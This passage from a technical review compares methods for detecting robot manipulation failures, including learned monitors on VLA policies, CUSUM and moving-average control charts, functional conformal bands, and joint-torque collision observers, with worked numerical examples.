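FPR is the false-alarm rate and TPR_early is the early detection rate. A is the average early detection rate, expressed as a percentage, as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 40%, the paper's upper limit for a practical monitor. A monitor that caught every failure early without false alarms would score 100.

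The score for guessing is 20. If a monitor raises an alarm at the first step of a randomly chosen 10% of rollouts, its false-alarm rate and its early detection rate are both 10%. The two rates are equal at any other percentage too, so the average early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40% is 20%.

The table gives the scores on tasks the monitors were not trained on. SAFE-LSTM is the version of SAFE with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) also uses the policy's internal activations.

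| Unfamiliar tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | FailureSpot | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 44.7 | 17.5 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 20.4 | 28.0 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| GR00T, real arm | 25.8 | 25.1 | not tested | not tested |

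VLA-TuG's scores range from 25.8 to 47.9 and STAC's from 17.5 to 36.4. VLA-TuG is clearly better than guessing in simulation but only slightly better on the real arm, where its scores had a standard deviation of 11.6 points between runs. STAC is close to guessing in two of its five settings. Podolinsky and colleagues reimplemented all the rival monitors. They built FailureSpot from its description because its code wasn't public, so the original FailureSpot might do better.

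With a 10% false-alarm target on LIBERO-X's unfamiliar tasks, VLA-TuG caught 35% of failures at or before the onset and raised false alarms in 16% of successful rollouts. With a 20% target, it caught 62% of failures at or before the onset, but its false-alarm rate rose to 37%.

These results support a weaker claim than the one in *AEGIS*. Some failures show early warning signs, and many do on familiar tasks, since VLA-TuG scored 67 to 75 on such tasks in simulation. The signs it learned carry over only partly to new tasks. Failures that this monitor missed may still have had warning signs.

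Training data strongly affects how early the alarms come. Podolinsky and colleagues train VLA-TuG only on the part of each failed rollout before the onset, because they suspect that later steps teach a monitor what a failed attempt looks like instead of what leads to one. To check, they trained a second version that also learned from everything after the onset and, of the steps before it, counted only those in the last 2.4 seconds as failure. On familiar tasks in one LIBERO-X split, this version scored 24.1, barely above guessing, compared with 67.9 for VLA-TuG.

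### Alarms that come slightly too late

The early detection rate suits abrupt failures but is too strict for stalls. An alarm one second after the arm freezes counts as a miss, although the robot may still have 43 seconds left.

A robustness check by Podolinsky and colleagues suggests roughly how many alarms fall into this gap. They moved every onset two seconds later and recalculated the scores without retraining. On unfamiliar LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5, STAC's score rose from 36.4 to 53.2, while VLA-TuG's rose from 47.9 to 55.4. So in that setting many of STAC's alarms come within two seconds after the onset, which fits Agia's description of what Sentinel is for. Such alarms would be early enough for a stall but too late to prevent a broken mug.

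In the other settings, STAC gained only 4 to 10 points from the two extra seconds. VLA-TuG gained about 2 points on LIBERO-X, so most of the failures it misses there are ones it would catch much later or not at all.

The definition of onset can also shift results by seconds. Ahmed and colleagues take the first stage of the task that the failed rollout never reaches and set the onset at the time by which a fixed share of successful rollouts had reached it. If the last drop came earlier, they use the time of that drop instead. If an arm freezes at 5 seconds but successful arms typically grasp the mug at 8, the onset is at about 8 seconds. An alarm at 7 seconds would then be early, but it would be two seconds late if onset were defined as the moment the arm froze.

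### FailureSpot and the OpenVLA warning study

Ma and colleagues reviewed LIBERO-10 rollouts frame by frame and marked the onset of failure, when the robot first clearly departed from its task. They ran three VLAs for 500 rollouts each, and the VLAs failed in 93, 193 and 231 rollouts. They then tried 15 alarm thresholds. At the threshold that best separated normal from failing moments, the average alarm in failed rollouts came before the average onset.

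An average alarm time earlier than the average failure onset is encouraging, but it can hide late alarms. Suppose ten failures all begin halfway through the rollout. If five alarms come at 10% of the rollout and five at 80%, the average alarm comes at 45%, before onset, even though half of the alarms are late. An early detection rate, the share of failures detected before onset, would show this.

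The most common failures Ma and colleagues found were repeated useless grasps, near-motionless arms and large movements that achieved nothing. These all last for a while, so the result provides little evidence about drops or sudden collisions.

The other study gives reason for caution about early warnings. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which cut its success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a simple classifier on the policy's internal activations to recognise the last steps before a failure.

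The classifier's AUROC was 0.972, which means that it scored a step shortly before failure higher than an earlier step about 97% of the time. But the researchers fitted and tested it on rollouts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, which makes telling the steps apart much easier. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

Even the best version averaged 3.32 warnings per rollout with a clear view. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such rollouts without any interference. But three warnings per task would still be too many for a human supervisor.

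Mahato and Ren also report how far ahead of the failure the warnings came, with values from 164 to 444, but they give no unit. If these are simulator steps at 20 per second, the best-ranking classifier warned about 9 seconds (182 steps) in advance when the warning triggered a dummy action.

However, it was trained to recognise only the last 20 steps (one second). Under occlusion it also gave ten warnings per rollout, and with that many, one will come long before the failure by chance. A long lead time is therefore useful only if the false-alarm rate is low. The weaker classifiers mostly had longer lead times, and all the lead times above 370 came from the simplest method, which had an AUROC of at most 0.67.

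### The missing comparison

The lead time can't be worked out from an alarm time given only as a share of the rollout's length, such as the 0.30 reported by Römer and colleagues. Doubling the time limit would halve the share without making the alarm any earlier. On LIBERO-X, an alarm at 30% of the time limit comes about 3 seconds after object displacement begins on average, which is too late to help. On LIBERO-10, an alarm at the same share comes at 7.8 seconds, roughly 4 seconds before displacement begins on average.

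*PREFAIL* measures timeliness as the percentage of the movement the robot completes before the intervention, so this measure has the same problem unless the reader knows how long the movement takes.

None of these studies reports lead time separately for gradual and abrupt failures. Podolinsky and colleagues label the mode and onset of every failure but don't break down the early detection rate by mode. Object displacements make up 11% of failures on LIBERO-X, so VLA-TuG could have missed them all and still caught 35% of all failures early.

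Mahato and Ren log drops, wrong objects and stalls separately, but average the lead times over all of them. The recorded event times also mark different points in a failure. The drop detector fires once the object has fallen and separated from the gripper, close to the moment of harm. The stall detector fires when the robot has made too little progress over 25 steps, well after the stall began.

Part of the gap would take little work to close. Podolinsky and colleagues have released the labels and activations for 3,180 simulated rollouts, which other researchers could use to calculate separate early detection rates for stalls and displacements. Calculating lead times would also require the time of the harm, which these labels don't include. For collisions, a simulator could provide it by recording when the contact force first exceeds a limit.

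## Why do single-step thresholds suit abrupt changes and accumulated scores gradual ones?

If a failure lifts the score far above its normal noise, one high score is enough evidence for an alarm. If it lifts the score only slightly, no single score stands out, and a monitor has to add up many scores to detect the difference. Single-step thresholds therefore tend to suit abrupt failures, which often cause large changes in the score, and accumulated scores tend to suit gradual failures, which often cause small ones. But the better choice depends on how large the change is and how long it lasts, and an abrupt failure can cause a small change.

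### How shifts and noise add up

Suppose a failure score fluctuates around zero during normal operation and around a higher mean, δ, from the onset of failure. The noise is independent across steps and has a standard deviation of σ.

The sum of the next n scores then contains nδ from the failure. The noise partly cancels, because some of it is positive and some negative. Its variances add up to nσ², so its standard deviation is σ√n. The ratio of signal to noise is

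nδ / (σ√n) = √n · δ/σ

If the shift is half as large as the noise at each step, the shift-to-noise ratio of an accumulated score is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after nine and 3 after 36. For a monitor that uses only the latest score, the ratio stays at 0.5 however long the failure lasts.

Summing scores makes a brief change harder to detect. If the score jumps by J for a single step, the signal-to-noise ratio is J/σ at that step and J/(σ√n) in a sum of n scores. A jump of six standard deviations is unmistakable in a single score, but its ratio falls to 1.2 in a sum of 25 scores and 0.6 in a sum of 100.

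### A rollout of 100 steps

Take a rollout with 100 scores, independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a target of 5% false alarms per rollout.

All 100 normal scores must stay below a single-step threshold with probability 0.95. Each one must therefore stay below it with probability 0.95^(1/100), or 0.99949, which puts the threshold at about 3.28. A jump of 6 crosses it unless the noise at that step is below −2.72, so the monitor catches the jump at once with probability 0.997. A lasting shift of 0.5 crosses it only when the noise exceeds 2.78, which happens at 0.27% of steps, so the monitor catches the shift within 50 steps only about 13% of the time.

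A running sum of the same scores is a random walk. Once it crosses a limit, it is about equally likely to end above or below that limit, so the chance of crossing at some point is about twice the chance of ending above it. The sum of 100 scores has a standard deviation of 10, so keeping the chance of a crossing to about 5% requires a limit of 1.96 × 10 = 19.6.

If the sum is zero when the failure begins, a shift of 0.5 takes it to the limit in about 39 steps, and the monitor detects the shift within 50 steps about 80% of the time. A one-step jump of 6 raises the sum by less than a third of the limit. Even if the jump comes at the start, the chance of an alarm by the end of the rollout rises only from 5% to about 17%. If the jump persists, the sum reaches 18 after three steps and crosses the limit on the fourth.

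The same calculation for other lasting shifts shows where the advantage changes hands:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Single-step threshold of 3.28, average steps to alarm | Running sum with limit 19.6, approximate steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 370 | 39 |
| 1 | 89 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 4 |

Single-step thresholds and accumulated scores perform equally well at a shift of about 2. Every failure in the table begins abruptly, so the speed of onset can't explain the difference between the rows.

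Accumulating a gradually rising score doesn't always give an earlier alarm than a single-step threshold. If the score climbs by 0.05 per step, the sum crosses its limit after about 28 steps, whereas the single-step threshold takes about 37 steps to reach a 50% chance of an alarm. But at 0.15 per step, the two methods take about the same time.

Faster drift favours the single-step threshold. Suppose an arm drifts towards a cabinet at 1 centimetre per second, the position measurement has 1 centimetre of noise and the monitor gets a score every 400 milliseconds. The score rises by 0.4 per step. The single-step threshold has a better than even chance of an alarm after seven steps, or 2.8 seconds, while the sum takes ten steps, or 4 seconds. The latest position is better evidence than the sum, even though most people would call this failure gradual. With 1 millimetre of noise, the arm would drift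 past the single-step threshold in one step, and adding up scores would not help.

### Four rules from factory monitoring

Manufacturers had to choose between single-step thresholds and accumulated scores long before robots used learned policies. A worn tool might make every part slightly too wide, while a broken one might ruin the next part. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring production, gives the standard rules for both cases.

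Walter Shewhart's chart is a single-step threshold. It raises an alarm when a measurement x is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean μ:

|x − μ| > 3σ

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, comes from the statistician E. S. Page. It first standardises the measurement as y = (x − μ)/σ. Then it adds up the excess over an allowance k and starts again from zero whenever the sum would become negative:

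C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + y_t − k), with an alarm when C_t > h

This version detects increases, and a second sum can detect decreases. The reset matters because it keeps the CUSUM from falling below zero. A plain running sum includes every earlier step, so it can be well below zero when a failure begins. After 50 normal steps in the example above, the plain sum has a standard deviation of about 7. If it is at −7 when the failure begins, it has to rise by 26.6 to reach the limit. With a shift of 0.5, that would take 53 steps, and the rollout would be over by then.

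The textbook chapter shows the calculation on 15 simulated measurements, with the mean rising by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. No measurement falls outside the three-sigma limits, so the Shewhart chart never raises an alarm. With k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of h = 5, the CUSUM takes the values 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and 5.9 after the change, so it raises an alarm on the fifth measurement.

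An exponentially weighted moving average gives older measurements steadily less weight:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}

A measurement from m steps ago has the weight λ(1 − λ)^m. With λ = 0.2, the weight halves about every three steps. The alarm limit lies L standard deviations of z above or below the normal mean, at

μ ± Lσ √( λ/(2 − λ) · [1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)] )

The term in square brackets narrows the limits at the start, when z has had little time to vary. In the same simulated data, this average signals on the third measurement after the change, two measurements before the CUSUM does.

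A slope rule fits a straight line to the last w scores and raises an alarm if the line is too steep. With independent noise, the slope has a standard deviation of

σ √( 12 / (w(w² − 1)) )

The standard deviation of the fitted slope is 0.039σ per step for 20 scores and 0.014σ for 40, so doubling the window cuts the noise by almost two thirds but slows the response. A slope rule also responds to change and not to level, so if a score rises to a new level and stays there, the slope returns to zero once the window has moved past the rise. A one-step jump of 6σ at the end of a 20-step window produces a slope only 2.2 times its standard deviation.

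A longer window makes any score computed over it less noisy but slower to react. In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how varied a robot's recent actions are and how well each one predicts the next. They can't compute the first value until the robot has executed a full window of steps, and they choose the window's length to balance noise against delay. On an arm that produces one score every 400 milliseconds, a 20-score window would take 8 seconds to fill.

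### What the average run lengths show

Engineers compare such rules by their average run length, the average number of measurements up to an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. The textbook chapter gives these values for charts that watch for shifts in both directions, assuming a known mean and standard deviation:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart, limits at 3σ | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Moving average, λ = 0.2 | Moving average, λ = 0.4 |
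|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 | 370.37 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 | 58.45 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 | 12.71 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 1.95 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, even though it causes fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart becomes faster somewhere between 2 and 3 standard deviations. At a shift of 5, the Shewhart chart needs 1.02 measurements on average and the CUSUM needs 1.69, a small difference unless each measurement takes 400 milliseconds.

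The last column weakens the case for the simple rule, because the moving average with λ = 0.4 has the same false-alarm performance as the Shewhart chart and detects every shift in the table faster, including the largest. Giving some weight to past observations therefore has almost no disadvantage if the change lasts.

Accumulation is a greater disadvantage if the change lasts only one step. At these settings, the Shewhart chart catches a one-step jump of 6 immediately with a probability of 99.9%. The probability is about 97% for the moving average with λ = 0.4, 75% for the one with λ = 0.2, and at least 69% for the CUSUM. The moving averages and the CUSUM still do far better than the plain running sum. An accumulated score that forgets or resets can still respond to a jump, so a poor result for a plain sum is weak evidence about accumulation in general.

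The control limits used in factories would cause too many false alarms on a robot. A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 370 would raise a false alarm in about 24% of successful 100-step rollouts.

Production lines also run indefinitely, while a robot starts a new rollout every minute or so. These frequent restarts make it interesting to start the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero. The textbook chapter reports that this head start shortens the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the average run length without a shift falls only from 465 to 430. It would suit a failure that is present from the beginning, such as a policy that heads for the wrong object as soon as the arm moves. However, the monitor would get the head start in every rollout, so the added risk of a false alarm would recur each time.

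### When CUSUM is the best possible rule

The allowance k has a precise justification. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, compare how probable a score y is after a shift of δ with how probable it is before. The logarithm of that ratio is

δ(y − δ/2)

A CUSUM with k = δ/2 therefore adds up the evidence for a shift of δ, apart from a constant factor. That is why engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect.

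Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, CUSUM is close to optimal among rules with the same minimum average time to a false alarm. He judged each rule by its average detection delay in the worst case, with the least favourable time for the change and the least favourable scores before it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion, even when false alarms are more frequent.

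These results apply to large shifts as well as small ones. For a lasting shift of 6, the optimal k is 3. Normal scores almost never exceed that allowance, so the sum is almost always zero. If h is 0.28, any score above 3.28 triggers an alarm, just as it would with the single-step threshold. A single-step threshold is therefore nearly the same as a CUSUM tuned for very large changes. Auburn University's course notes, *INSY 7330-6*, describe CUSUM as mainly a tool for gradual shifts that can also beat a Shewhart chart on sudden ones. In the table above, CUSUM loses at a shift of 3 because its k of 0.5 suits a shift of 1.

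The proofs assume that the scores are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change lasts. A robot monitor rarely meets any of these conditions. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so their scores are too. Nobody knows in advance how much a dropped mug will raise the score. The rise may also be brief, and if it lasts only one step and the scores are independent, only that step's score contains evidence of it. The proofs also constrain the average time to a false alarm over an endless sequence, whereas a robot's owner cares about the share of successful rollouts that the monitor interrupts.

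### Correlated scores

Correlation between steps weakens accumulated scores most, because their advantage depends on noise cancelling out. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.8, which falls by the same factor with each further step. The standard deviation of a 100-step sum is then about 29 instead of 10. If the limit stayed at 19.6, roughly half of all successful rollouts would trigger false alarms. Reducing that to 5% would mean raising the limit to about 57. A shift of 0.5 would take about 115 steps to reach that limit, which is longer than the 100-step rollout.

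Calibrating on the highest score of each successful rollout would set the higher limit automatically, since it uses the sums as they are. This would keep false alarms down but couldn't restore the lost sensitivity.

Some differences never cancel at all. If the kitchen is darker than usual, every score in the rollout may be slightly higher. Let τ be the standard deviation of this offset between rollouts. After n steps, the ratio of signal to noise is

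nδ / √(nσ² + n²τ²)

For large n this approaches δ/τ. With a shift of 0.5 and an offset of 0.25, it can't exceed 2, however long the monitor runs. Engineers should therefore check how much a score's average varies between successful rollouts before adding it up.

### Slow successes

A sum of scores that are never negative can only grow, so it also measures elapsed time. Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug in a drawer. Successful rollouts take 40 steps and add 1 to the sum at each step, and the alarm triggers when the sum exceeds 48. If the arm works normally but needs 50 steps, it triggers a false alarm at step 49, just before it puts the mug in the drawer. Sentinel's STAC score is a running sum of this kind.

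An accumulated score can make a monitor look better than it is when failed rollouts last longer than successful ones. *SAFE* notes that the LIBERO simulator stops a rollout when the robot succeeds, while failed rollouts run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would separate the two groups perfectly. *SAFE* therefore compares each task's rollouts by their scores up to the length of that task's shortest rollout. Without such a correction, a test that compares final sums may measure little more than duration.

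CUSUM reduces the problem by subtracting the allowance from the score at every step, so a slow but otherwise normal rollout doesn't build up a high total if its scores stay below the allowance. However, this requires the normal score level to stay the same throughout the task, and in robot tasks it often changes. For example, a score might be high each time the gripper closes and low while the arm moves freely.

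### The unused allowance early in a rollout

The mug example has a second flaw. The limit of 48 is set high enough to allow for the sum over a complete successful rollout, so early in the rollout the sum is still well below the limit.

Suppose the robot starts to fail after step 5, and the sum grows by 2 per step from then on instead of 1. The sum is 5 at that point and has to pass 48 to raise the alarm, which takes 22 steps. If the failure began after step 30, the sum would be 30, and the alarm would come after 10 steps. The delay is more than twice as long for the early failure, although the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

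A time-varying threshold removes this difference. If the threshold is always 8 above the normal sum for that step, a failing robot's sum closes the gap by 1 per step and crosses the threshold after about 9 steps, whenever the failure begins.

The threshold can be tighter still if the sums from successful rollouts differ less early in a rollout than late. If their spread grows with the square root of time and the margin reaches 8 at step 40, the margin at step 9 is 3.8. The failure that begins after step 5 then triggers an alarm after 4 steps.

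In one simulated setting in *SAFE*, with a 15% false-alarm target, the version of the monitor that adds up its outputs predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. Each step adds less than 1 to the score, so a fixed limit would have to be below 1 to raise alarms this early, and ordinary successful runs would probably cross it later. However, the robot has hardly moved after one step, so these alarms may mostly reflect the task's difficulty.

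Time-varying thresholds help with single-step scores too. If the score normally reaches 3 while the gripper closes and stays near 0 while the arm carries the mug, a fixed threshold has to be above 3. A score of 2.5 during carrying would be very unusual, but it wouldn't trigger an alarm.

### How functional conformal bands work

A functional conformal band sets a threshold for every step but keeps to one false-alarm target for the whole rollout. It does this by treating the scores from a rollout as a single curve over time. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use such a band in their monitor FAIL-Detect, described in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, following a method that Jacopo Diquigiovanni and colleagues developed for curves in general.

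The procedure starts with a set of successful rollouts, which the engineers divide into groups A and B.

1. From group A, they calculate the mean score μ_t at each step.
2. Also from group A, they choose a scale s_t, which determines how the width of the band varies over time.
3. For each rollout j in group B, they find the largest scaled deviation above the mean:

D_j = max over t of (score_t − μ_t) / s_t

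4. They rank the values of D_j and take the one that matches the false-alarm target. This is h.
5. The threshold at each step is μ_t + h · s_t.

(The paper prints the subtraction in step 3 the other way round, which would measure dips below the mean. An upper limit needs the score minus the mean.)

For example, suppose the mean sum is 10 at step 10 and 30 at step 30, with scales of 2 and 4. A rollout in group B has sums of 13 and 34 at those steps. Its scaled deviations are 1.5 and 1, so its D is 1.5 if no other step has a higher deviation. If h is 2, the threshold is 14 at step 10 and 38 at step 30.

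Step 3 reduces each rollout to a single number, so the guarantee is the same as for calibration on the maximum score. The guarantee requires computing the mean and scale from group A alone, so that a new successful rollout is exchangeable with those in group B.

Xu and colleagues use two scales. One is constant, which gives a band of equal width along the mean, like the threshold 8 above the normal sum. The other is the largest deviation from the mean at each step among the rollouts in group A, after removing the most extreme rollouts, so the band is wider where successful rollouts vary more. Either scale gives a valid guarantee, but a poor choice delays failure detection.

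The band has limitations. It depends on elapsed time, not on the robot's progress. If the gripper usually closes at step 15 and the score peaks there, a robot that is five steps late will have its peak at step 20, where the threshold may be low. Late rollouts in the calibration data widen the band, which makes failures harder to detect. If rollouts end on success, the later part of the band is also estimated from fewer and fewer successes. The band in FAIL-Detect has only an upper limit, so the monitor won't raise an alarm if a stalled robot produces unusually low scores, perhaps because its action chunks agree perfectly.

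### FAIL-Detect on simulated and real robots

FAIL-Detect combines this band with scores that use almost no history. Its best score, logpZO, takes in only the two latest sets of camera features and robot positions. Xu and colleagues train a network f to turn such observations, taken from successful demonstrations, into random Gaussian noise. For a new observation O, they compute

Z = O + f(O, 0), with the score ‖Z‖²

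If the observation resembles the training data, Z looks like ordinary noise and its squared length is moderate. If the robot has lost its grip on an object, the training data contains nothing similar, and the squared length tends to be much larger. Computing each score takes about 0.04 seconds.

In Xu and colleagues' examples, the score crosses the band when a square nut slips out of the gripper and when two arms drop a hammer. Both events fit the usual rule that single-step thresholds suit abrupt changes. But the monitor also detects a slower failure, in which an arm doesn't complete a fold in a towel. A score that measures how unusual the scene looks can be high at a single step even if the scene became unusual gradually. Xu and colleagues show only a selection of examples, and they name the lack of longer histories as a limitation of their scores.

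Averaged over the settings, the best score in each reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best scores were chosen after the results were known. *SAFE* also found that logpZO adapts poorly to new tasks. When trained on VLA activations, it had an average AUROC in simulation of 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on unfamiliar ones.

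In the most direct test of the threshold itself, Xu and colleagues compared STAC's fixed limit with a time-varying replacement. They used four simulated tasks, each with and without a camera bump that moved the view by 10 centimetres during the rollout. Times are in simulator steps. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm.

| Task | Average time to complete the task | Alarm time, fixed limit | Alarm time, time-varying | Accuracy, fixed limit | Accuracy, time-varying |
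|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on peg | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Same, camera bump | 195 | 373 | 118 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Hammer handover | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Same, camera bump | 484 | 638 | 241 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Tool hanging | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Same, camera bump | 505 | 675 | 304 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Can in bin | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Same, camera bump | 116 | 386 | 208 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

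With the fixed limit, the average alarm came after the average completion time in all eight settings, as the unused allowance would suggest. The time-varying threshold made the average alarm earlier in every setting, and in six it came before the average completion time.

Accuracy doubled on the square-nut task but fell in three settings, two of them with a camera bump. Xu and colleagues calibrated the bands without the bump, so the false-alarm guarantee didn't apply in those two. They also average detection time over test rollouts, so false alarms during successful rollouts may account for part of the gain in speed. The comparison supports using time-varying thresholds for earlier alarms, but it doesn't show that they separate failures from successes better.

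On real robots, Xu and colleagues often had too few successes to calibrate the band's width for their target of 5% false alarms. That target requires at least 19 successes. They had 12 to 23, depending on the setting, and five of their eight calibrations used fewer than 19.

Changing the scene caused more problems. Some tests started with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar blue spatula, or replaced the usual white and grey cleaning towels with a green one. With bands calibrated under the original conditions, most scores became less accurate, and sometimes the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every successful rollout. Many of those successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest they should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable if jerky motion is dangerous, but an owner who only wants a folded towel would consider the alarms false. Recalibrating on successes from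 the new scene helped, but requires new rollouts whenever the scene changes.

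## How are collisions, drops and erratic motion detected?

A robot arm can detect a collision by comparing its actual motion with the motion its motors should produce. Detection takes about 5 milliseconds in a hard impact, but the alarm comes after contact. An object may slip before it drops, which gives a short warning, though usually only a fast reflex in the gripper can use it. STAC, the detector in Sentinel, detects erratic motion by adding up evidence over the whole rollout, which makes it the main exception to the rule that single-step thresholds suit abrupt failures.

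### Estimating contact from joint torques

A robot arm can detect a collision without touch sensors, using only its own joint measurements. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) compare several such methods in *Robot Collisions* and recommend the momentum observer. It estimates the external torque on each joint, which is the torque that the motors, gravity and the arm's own motion don't explain.

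The most direct method would calculate the total torque from the arm's acceleration and subtract the known parts. But most robots measure only joint positions, and differentiating those twice to get acceleration amplifies the noise. Calculating momentum requires only velocity, so one differentiation is enough.

Suppose a motor applies 6 newton-metres to a joint and gravity applies 4 newton-metres against it. The joint's momentum should rise at a rate of 2 newton-metres. If it instead falls at a rate of 6 newton-metres, something outside the robot must be applying 8 newton-metres against the motor.

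For a whole arm, the momentum is p = M(q)q̇, where q stands for the joint positions, q̇ for their velocities and M for the arm's inertia. The observer computes a residual r for each joint:

r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ_m + Cᵀq̇ − g + r) ds ]

Here τ_m is the motor torque, g is the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity, and Cᵀq̇ covers the forces that moving joints exert on each other. K is a gain that the engineers choose. If the model of the arm is exact and friction is negligible, the residual follows the external torque τ_ext according to

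dr/dt = K(τ_ext − r)

During free motion r stays at zero. After a contact it rises towards the external torque, and it decays once the contact ends.

This method suits learned policies because it works for any motion. Some industrial robots instead record the motor torques along a fixed path and raise an alarm when later torques differ too much from the recording. Haddadin and colleagues point out that this approach is useless when the robot generates its trajectory as it moves, as it does under a learned policy.

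### The threshold and the gain

The alarm rule is a single-step threshold on each joint's residual. Haddadin and colleagues set the threshold by moving the robot without contact for a long time, taking the largest residual at each joint and adding a small safety margin.

Setting each joint's threshold at its recorded maximum plus a safety margin resembles conformal calibration on the maximum score, but the engineers don't choose a false-alarm rate. If they record 50 comparable motions, a new one has a 1/51 chance, about 2%, of exceeding the old maximum at a given joint. With seven joints, the chance that at least one exceeds its maximum could be as high as 14%, which the safety margin has to reduce.

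By the equation for dr/dt, the residual is an exponentially weighted average, like the one used in factory monitoring. Haddadin and colleagues could set K between 25 and 75 per second on their robot, so the weight of a past torque halves every 9 to 28 milliseconds. By the end of a 400-millisecond action chunk, the first measurement has almost no weight. The rule is therefore a single-step threshold on the policy's time scale, but an accumulated score on the time scale of the joint sensors, which take about 1,000 measurements a second.

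The short memory depends on the r inside the integral. Without it, small errors would build up indefinitely. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation and Effects of Uncertainty* (2025), which adapts the method to flexible, snake-like robots, warns that summing measurement noise and model errors causes false alarms.

The gain determines which contacts the robot misses. Suppose the threshold at the elbow is 4 newton-metres:

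| External torque at the elbow | Result with K = 25 | Result with K = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 newton-metres, lasting | Alarm after 20 ms | Alarm after 7 ms |
| 5 newton-metres, lasting | Alarm after 64 ms | Alarm after 21 ms |
| 10 newton-metres for 10 ms | No alarm, residual peaks at 2.2 | Alarm after 7 ms |
| 3 newton-metres, lasting | No alarm | No alarm |

The higher gain does better in the first three rows but lets through more noise. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) describes the same trade-off for robots whose legs move a shared platform. Too much noise causes false alarms, while a low gain causes delays and eventually missed contacts. The paper addresses this by adding inertial sensors.

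Haddadin and colleagues suggest another solution, filtering the same signal in two ways. Errors in the model of the arm mostly change slowly, so a filter that removes slow changes makes the detector more sensitive to hard, fast impacts. A second filter with a smaller gain can run in parallel to detect lasting pushes. This combination follows the simple rule, with a short memory for abrupt contacts and a longer one for gradual contacts.

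### Reaction times after an impact

Haddadin and colleagues drove a lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the detector responded about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise. Part of the delay came from the arm's flexible joints and links, which passed the impact on to the torque sensors late.

In a separate test, a person blocked the moving arm with a hand, and the arm came to rest in about 200 milliseconds. The two times don't describe a single collision, but a blow that lasts 10 milliseconds would end long before the arm stopped. The alarm can keep the arm from pushing further or trapping someone against a table, but it can't prevent the first impact.

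The momentum observer can detect a collision only once contact has begun, because the external torque is zero until something touches the arm. Haddadin and colleagues treat collision avoidance as a separate phase, which typically needs cameras or other external sensors. They add that people move roughly ten times as fast as typical robots with high gear ratios, so no robot can be guaranteed in advance to avoid every collision.

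Still, 5 milliseconds is much less than the 54 to 454 milliseconds that a policy-based monitor needed in the simulated setup. The collision detector doesn't have to wait for the next action chunk. If the policy has just output 400 milliseconds of motion into a cabinet, a detector in the low-level controller can interrupt that motion.

### When contact is part of the task

The observer also registers the intended contact that a manipulation policy has to make. If the arm pushes the drawer shut with 15 newtons, half a metre from the elbow's axis, it produces 7.5 newton-metres at the elbow. In the blocking test, Haddadin and colleagues set each joint's threshold at 5% of its maximum torque, or 4 newton-metres at the elbow. These thresholds caused no false alarms during free motion, but the elbow's would cause one every time the robot closed the drawer.

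Engineers could raise the elbow threshold to 8 newton-metres, but then a collision at the same distance would trigger an alarm only if its force exceeded 16 newtons, even while the arm was moving through empty space. Calibrating on successful rollouts would have the same effect, since the highest residual in each rollout would probably come from the push. A time-varying threshold would help if the push always came at about the same time, but with learned policies the timing often varies by seconds.

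Lifting an object can also look like a collision. Haddadin and colleagues attached a 2.4-kilogram mass to the arm without including it in the model, and the observer correctly estimated a downward force of about 23.5 newtons. Picking up a heavy pan would produce the same kind of reading.

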